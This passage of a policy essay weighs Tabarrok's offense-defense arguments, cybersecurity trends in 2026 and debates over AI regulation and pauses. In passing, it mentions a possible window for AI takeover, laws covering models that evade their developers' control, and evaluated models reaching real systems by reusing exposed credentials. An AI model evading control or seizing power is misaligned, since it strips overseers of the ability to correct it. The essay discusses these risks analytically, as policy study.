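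Tabarrok argues that the more valuable a target is, the more its owner can afford to spend on protecting it. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president, but presidents did not start dying more often, because the Secret Service bought an armored car and put them behind glass. Similarly, if $10,000 of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any countermeasure that worked and cost less than $10 billion rather than lose all its carriers.

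A new weapon costs the defender the value of the target or the price of protecting it, whichever is less. That can still be a lot. If protecting the carrier costs $1 billion, the navy avoids 90% of the loss but spends 100,000 times as much as the attacker. A commenter complained that Tabarrok had assumed countermeasures would stay cheap. Tabarrok agreed that defenders could face extra costs but said his point was that people often greatly overestimate those costs.

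This answers several objections to the first essay. Cannons and machine guns can change the balance between attack and defense without changing the long-run death rate if armies adapt, and the same applies to hackers and online shops. It also partly answers Wei Dai, since bulletproof glass works even if the assassin doesn't care about surviving.

But the argument holds only if a defense exists, costs less than the loss it would prevent, and arrives in time. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* remarked that the defense against nuclear weapons has so far consisted of convincing people not to use them. In biology, cost is a serious problem. Chris Said wrote under the first essay that if new viruses became easy to design, people might need hundreds of vaccines. If that proved impossible, he wrote, they would have to fall back on isolation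 or on sterilizing indoor spaces with ultraviolet light.

The largest gap in the argument is timing, because defenders have to see a threat coming or survive the first attack and learn from it. A commenter on the second essay argued that adversaries stay in balance when the balance changes slowly relative to how fast they adapt, and that AI could change it too quickly. The commenter's example was foxes and rabbits, whose numbers rise and fall together for generations. When someone replied that foxes rarely drive rabbits extinct, the commenter answered that rabbits have places to hide, and that extinctions are common among insects in a sealed jar. Gwern's unused weapons and O'Keefe's brief window for an AI takeover raise the same timing problem, which the price of oil doesn't help assess.

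Tabarrok's examples also each have one owner who pays for protection and bears the loss. But most of the benefit of protection against a pandemic goes to people other than the buyer. This benefit to others is an externality like those he finds in research, and his account of antibiotics suggests that a defense can be worth far more than it costs and still not get built.

### When more effort helps the defender

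Neither essay has a model of how the balance changes as both sides become more capable. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, built one. In their cybersecurity model, a program has N hidden flaws, and the attacker and defender search for them at random. The attacker finds A, the defender finds D, and the attacker can use only those that the defender missed. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of usable flaws is

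A × (N − D) ÷ N

If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has 10 × 90 ÷ 100 = 9 usable flaws that the defender missed. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25, and if each finds 90, the attacker has 9 again. Equal improvements in both sides' tools therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later, because the defender eventually misses very few flaws. The same pattern appears in their model of a ground invasion, where a thin line has gaps but a large enough army can cover the whole front.

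Missile defense works differently, because doubling both the incoming missiles and the interceptors doubles the hits. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, or 5 out of 20 and 50 out of 200. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to form a solid wall. They also consider drone swarms, including an attack much like the one on Tabarrok's carrier, and think growth would help attackers at first. It might later help defenders who can fill the surrounding air with their own drones, but they call this far from certain. They leave pathogens to future work.

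Tom Cunningham, an economist, reviewed this literature in unfinished notes from 2025. He adds a distinction between defenders who can fix a weakness and those who can only monitor it. If they can fix each one they find, better searching favors them because the weaknesses eventually run out. If they can only monitor, they run out of attention first and attackers gain. Cunningham reads Tabarrok's second essay as a warning against looking only at the first effect of a weapon. His own example, which is less optimistic than Tabarrok's, is that people will go outside less if there are killer drones.

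### Cybersecurity in 2026

AI now finds so many software flaws that the model's later stage is imaginable. In February 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source software. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 and confirmed about 91%. The volunteers and companies that maintain the software received 1,596 reports, but only 97 fixes, or about 6%, had gone in by May 22. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the numbers odd and criticized Anthropic for withholding details.

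Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. If each side finds 90 of 100 flaws but the defender fixes only a tenth of those it finds, the attacker has about 82 usable flaws instead of 9. Fixing flaws is therefore as important as finding them, and defenders may not have long to do it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, describes a study of AI hacking ability in which the newest model that anyone could download trailed the best closed models by 5.7 months.

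By autumn, many observers thought attackers were gaining. Google Threat Intelligence Group found in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. Microsoft said AI was speeding up everything from phishing to autonomous intrusions, as Markovic (2026) reported in *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns*. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects attacks to grow because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. A bank risks an outage if it lets an AI agent change its live systems, whereas an intruder loses little if an agent breaks something.

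Yet Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders, says UK official*, reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks. Research covered in THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) found faster attacks on a larger scale, but using methods that defenders already face. So far this fits Tabarrok's prediction fairly well, although a few months is a short test and successful intrusions can go unnoticed for a while.

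Defenders may also be able to eliminate some flaws without searching for them one by one. In formal verification, a programmer proves mathematically that software has a certain property, and a computer checks the proof. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI can automate the hardest and slowest parts of this work, and that large-scale proofs could free defenders from the race to patch. As a verification firm, Galois has an interest in making this argument, but a proof that rules out a class of errors does remove holes that an attacker could otherwise find.

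Each proof covers only the properties its author chose, and many break-ins don't depend on faulty code. Martin reports that during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Cunningham guesses that AI will help defenders protect servers and open-source code but will help attackers with targeted phishing. Once a forged email reads exactly like one from a colleague, a better detector can't catch it, so the recipient has to confirm the request some other way.

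## Government regulation of AI and proposals to pause it

Tabarrok expects government protection against AI risks to fail, although economists usually look to government when buyers have too little reason to pay for protection that benefits everyone. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, posted on April 22, 2024, he accepts that AI companies may be putting the world at risk and that competition may push them to move too fast. But he doesn't think this justifies government control, because governments have their own incentives to increase the worst risks.

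### Why officials might neglect the risk

The reasoning goes back to *Why Governments Can't be Trusted to Protect the Long-run Future*, which Tabarrok posted on November 3, 2023. A coal plant in West Virginia ignores the smoke that drifts over its neighbors, but the state gets votes and taxes from both the plant's side and the neighbors, so it has some reason to balance their interests. Four months later, he used the same industry as an example of a state failing to balance them. That reason disappears when the costs fall on foreigners or people not yet born, since neither can vote. He therefore predicts that governments will borrow too much and do too little about climate change. His evidence includes an international rule that made ships remove sulfur from their fuel in 2020, although sulfur pollution cools the planet, and the lack of an American carbon tax. The sulfur example is weak because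 the same pollution damages the lungs of people alive now.

The 2024 essay extends the argument to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's future prospects. Most of the harm would fall outside any one country and after the next election, so Tabarrok expects officials to ignore it. Officials do gain from military AI, predictive policing and propaganda, and from protecting organized groups such as copyright holders and drivers' unions. He predicts that they will slow down useful private AI, keep developing the dangerous uses, and train large models themselves, perhaps with less safety expertise than companies have. He argues that even people who want AI to slow down shouldn't welcome this, because the most dystopian uses would speed up relative to everything else.

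The claim about borders and elections is not enough to support his conclusion. About 340 million people live in the United States, so a 1% chance of extinction means 3.4 million expected American deaths. At $10 million a life, close to the figure US agencies use in cost-benefit analysis, those deaths would be a loss of $34 trillion, about as much as the country produces in a year. A government that cared only about its own living citizens would therefore have strong reason to act. If AGI is only a few years away, today's officials would also be among the victims.

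Seth Herd, a commenter on LessWrong, thought the obstacle was that few people in government understood the argument for existential risk, and that those who came to understand it might act for the sake of their children. Tabarrok's best evidence against this is a Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

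### Nuclear weapons and environmental reviews

Tabarrok cites nuclear technology as one precedent. Governments regulated it strictly, yet they raced one another to build the most dangerous weapons in history while the nuclear power industry stagnated. This supports his claim that civilian rules don't restrain armies, but it doesn't show that the rules made the arms race worse, since the United States had built and used atomic bombs before there was a civilian industry to regulate. He also omits that no terrorist group has ever obtained a nuclear weapon, largely because governments tightly control the uranium and plutonium needed to make one.

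His other precedent is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes US federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects that they build, fund or permit. Tabarrok considers the success of the 1970s environmental movement a reasonable upper limit on what AI safety advocates could achieve. The movement won laws that bound the federal government against its own interests, but he thinks those laws now obstruct the move away from fossil fuels. He says NEPA has exemptions for oil and gas but not solar or wind farms, and for highways but not high-speed rail. He also says the paperwork hurts a startup like Terraform Industries far more than it hurts Shell.

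Tabarrok is partly right about the exemptions. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress excused some oil and gas drilling on federal land from detailed review, including new wells at sites where companies had drilled in the previous five years. Congress gave wind and solar no equivalent exemption. But agencies can exempt types of project they consider harmless, and the Department of Energy had already exempted small solar installations when Tabarrok wrote. Eight days after his essay, it published a rule extending the exemption to larger installations on previously disturbed land. The highway exemptions mostly cover work along existing routes, and a new highway normally needs a full review, just as a new high-speed railway does. Many solar farms on private land never face NEPA because no federal agency is involved.

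Later events support his argument better than the law he described does. In April 2025 the Interior Department introduced emergency procedures that cut its reviews to about 28 days at most for oil, gas, coal and several other energy sources, but not for wind and solar. This turned an environmental law into an advantage for fossil fuels, much as Tabarrok had warned. He has continued to study the costs of environmental law, and his paper on how the Endangered Species Act reduces housing has since appeared in a journal, as Marginal Revolution reported in *The Binmen of Birmingham*.

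### Whether companies would do better

A LessWrong commenter called cousin_it asked why existential risk should be left to firms that care about the next quarter's profit if governments are too shortsighted to deal with it. Tabarrok answered with his example of the retiring farmer who protects the sale price of his land. He conceded that firms' incentives are also badly misaligned in important ways, but said the question was whether governments could be relied on to improve them.

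The farmer is a poor model for an AI company. A commenter on *Why Governments Can't be Trusted to Protect the Long-run Future* pointed out that the market prices damage to a field because the field has an owner. Nobody owns the climate or humanity's survival. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can take a step that adds $20 billion to its value but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would wipe out the company and do $100 trillion of damage to everyone else. The owners' expected loss is $10 billion, less than the $20 billion gain, so they go ahead. Everyone else has an expected loss of $1 trillion. The owners would be more careful if the disaster could kill them too, but they would still be counting only their own lives.

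Cousin_it also thought the argument about politicians would imply that democracy is pointless, since officials who followed only their own interests would obey the highest bidder. In practice, Cousin_it argued, people vote for representatives who share their concerns, and those concerns extend beyond the next election.

### General warnings and specific rules

Trevor Levin, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as tlevin, said the essay showed only that governments won't regulate AI well by default, while its title requires the much stronger claim that campaigning for particular rules does harm. Tabarrok replied that environmentalists had won the specific powers they asked for, and that governments later used those powers for other purposes. He added that making the case for fearing AI builds support for bad rules that the people making it never wanted.

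Levin objected that to draw a lesson from NEPA, Tabarrok would have to show that failures like it are more common or more relevant than successes such as the Clean Air Act, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting, and the bans on leaded gasoline and on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The type of law probably matters, because NEPA requires agencies to study harm but not to prevent it, while the ban on leaded gasoline removed the lead. Tabarrok's comparison therefore works best against proposals to make companies file studies and wait for permission before they train a model. He says many safety proposals are of this kind.

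Tabarrok later accepted one of Levin's examples, leaded gasoline. In his March 14, 2025 essay, *Most Externalities are Solved with Technology, Not Coordination*, he argues that inventions usually do more than laws to fix harms like pollution. Natural gas and diesel trains did more to clear Pittsburgh's smoke than a 1941 ordinance that the city didn't enforce until 1947. But he calls leaded gasoline a counterexample, because government emissions rules were a necessary push. A commenter on the essay argued that solar panels, which Tabarrok lists as a technological solution, became cheap only after decades of public research money and subsidies.

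In a comment on the 2024 essay, a forum member who posts as Mjreard had already raised the example of solar power. Mjreard said that supporters of Germany's investment in solar research in the early 2000s never had the option of a good overall energy policy, so they improved a bad one by adding solar research. In Mjreard's view, AI safety advocates compete with selfish lobbies, which will write the rules alone if the advocates stay away. Tabarrok called this fair but repeated that fear of AI could be used to justify bad policies. His remaining claim, a warning about the side effects of advocacy, is much weaker than the title of his essay.

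David Mathers challenged the link between regulation and military AI. He wrote that government can decide on each separately, and could leave OpenAI alone while spending heavily on weapons, or do the reverse. Because armies build on commercial research, rules that slow the companies should slow military AI too. This undermines Tabarrok's prediction that dangerous uses would gain ground, at least while the best models come from private companies.

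Mathers also cited the appointment of Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, to a senior position at the US AI Safety Institute. Oliver Sourbut, who worked at its British counterpart, agreed that some people in government took misalignment seriously but called the situation "contingent and precious". In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

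Military rivalry can also lead governments to regulate companies too little. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that since 2022 many policymakers have wanted to dismantle safety oversight because they fear another power will dominate AI. Abiri thinks national security calls for stronger rules. Tabarrok and Abiri both expect governments to race, but Tabarrok thinks they will hold back private AI as they do, while Abiri thinks they will remove whatever slows it down.

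### Kokotajlo's proposal and Ngo's doubts

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had recently left OpenAI, was frustrated with the essay. He said that people who want AGI regulated know that regulation often goes wrong, but they think leaving it unregulated is even more dangerous. He compared this to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise. He and Tabarrok continued the argument on Substack, where Kokotajlo said he wouldn't campaign for more AI regulation in general. He wanted specific rules that would be resistant to regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own interests.

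His minimal proposal would require companies to report publicly what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project. They would also have to publish the goals and constraints their AIs are supposed to have, and their reasons for believing the AIs have them. At the other extreme, he suggested moving all AGI research into a single United Nations project, where a diverse group of countries would vote on each major training run.

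Tabarrok's essay gives little reason to oppose the reporting rule. Disclosure gives officials few new powers, and outside experts can use the information even if the government ignores it. The rule's drawback is that rival companies and foreign armies would learn what is possible. His argument applies much more strongly to the United Nations project, because it would give the most powerful technology to governments that compete with one another.

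Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, partly agreed with Tabarrok. He had seen very little writing on how regulatory capture might increase existential risk. Some people think catastrophe is more than 80% likely, and Ngo thought the rules they would consider sufficient had a significant chance of leading to totalitarianism, or of putting AI in the hands of governments that are worse at alignment than companies. Another commenter said that nearly everyone they talked to in AI policy had considered such dangers. Ngo replied that he meant essays and papers, not brief brainstorming. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of very short stories in which regulation backfires, is a modest example of what he wanted.

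Tabarrok had expressed a similar fear in forum comments about the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that if a discovery let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with easily available materials, civilization would need to surveil everyone in the world. Tabarrok answered that governments rarely give up such powers, and that a state might even start pandemics to keep its position. He would rather leave decisions about technology to individuals, because the different choices other people make hedge against any one person's mistake. This works for most mistakes, but not for one that kills everybody.

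Concern about tyranny can also be a reason to support regulation. Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarianism, supported a pause partly because he thought AGI itself made totalitarianism more likely.

### What a one-year pause would have to achieve

A pause is a deliberate halt or delay in developing the most capable AI systems. Kokotajlo would have been happy with one but thought the corporations were too powerful to let it happen. He liked its simplicity, which makes it harder to capture than a complicated rule. He feared a selective pause that exempted the large companies leading the field, and he said disillusionment over this was part of why he left OpenAI.

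Matthew Barnett proposed a way to compare the lives a pause would save with the lives it would lose. About 0.7% of people die each year. If AGI would end death as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to 0.007 × 8 billion = 56 million deaths that AGI would have prevented. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. So a one-year pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points to save more people alive today than would die because of the delay.

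Barnett found it plausible that a pause could do this but was skeptical of people's explanations of how it would help. Kokotajlo expected a one-year pause right around the time of AGI to improve the odds by at least ten percentage points. That would save 800 million lives, about 14 times the number lost because of the pause. Tabarrok took no part in this exchange, and his essay doesn't take a position on a one-year pause.

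Much of the disagreement comes from how dangerous the two men thought AGI was. Barnett put the chance of catastrophe at not much more than 10%, so a year of work could lower it by ten points only by removing almost all of the danger. If the year removed a tenth of the danger, the risk would fall by one point and the pause would barely be worthwhile. Kokotajlo also guessed that a one-year pause would have about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. If one year lowered the risk by two points and ten years lowered it by four, the first year would easily exceed the 0.7-point reduction needed to justify it, but the other nine would lower the risk by only two more points when they needed to lower it by 6.3.

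The calculation overstates the number of deaths from a delay, because even a very capable AI would need time to develop treatments and get them to patients. But it leaves out the other benefits a delay would postpone. The essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI today with pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back progress on most other technologies too.

The length of delay that is justified depends far more on whether future generations are counted. On Barnett's figures, lowering the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about 1.4 years. According to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Bostrom once calculated that the same reduction could justify a delay of more than 10 million years, because his utilitarian framework also counts everyone who might live later. Both calculations assume that a pause lowers the risk, but it could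 raise the risk if companies stop while armies continue, as Tabarrok's argument suggests they might.

### State laws, the Pentagon and voluntary delays

In 2024 Tabarrok wrote that regulating misalignment was outside every government's Overton window, the range of policies that politicians are willing to consider. That stopped being true within two years. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time.

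These laws resemble Kokotajlo's reporting rule much more than they resemble NEPA, since developers don't need permission to train a model. The military part of Tabarrok's argument doesn't apply to states, which have no armies to equip with AI. But the laws are weak in ways he might have expected. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Developers send their assessments of the risks from internal use to a state office rather than to the public. In New York, the largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue.

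Some skeptics of regulation have accepted laws like these. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, opposed the stricter California bill SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 a year later, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. Ball still worries that early rules could address the wrong problem through institutions that AI companies control. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, is also skeptical of AI regulation in general, but is puzzled by writers who say they want narrow rules against catastrophe and then oppose the actual bills. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid overregulating now while they build the capacity to regulate well later. Tabarrok would object that a government may use that capacity for its own ends.

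The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence for that objection. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was unlawfully retaliating against it for its speech.

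Here a company wanted limits on dangerous uses and the government penalized it, which is very close to what Tabarrok predicted. But the Pentagon used powers over its suppliers that it would have had without any AI safety law, so the case also supports Mathers, who said that regulating companies and militarizing AI are separate choices. Opposing safety laws would not have protected Anthropic. Laws that limit the government's own use of AI might have, but they are hard to write because, as the legal think tank LawAI warns in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, Congress can't easily foresee all the choices agencies will make when they develop and use these systems.

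Companies can also slow down voluntarily, and some might if Tabarrok is right that owners have some reason to look ahead. Suppose a leading AI company delays training its next model by six weeks to improve security and alignment. If it continues its smaller experiments and its competitors keep working, the delay might postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

If all capabilities, including useful ones, arrive two and a half days later, the delay needs to lower the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points, or one chance in 20,000, to be justified under Barnett's method. Whether it does depends on how much safety work the company does in those six weeks and whether its competitors use the time to catch up.
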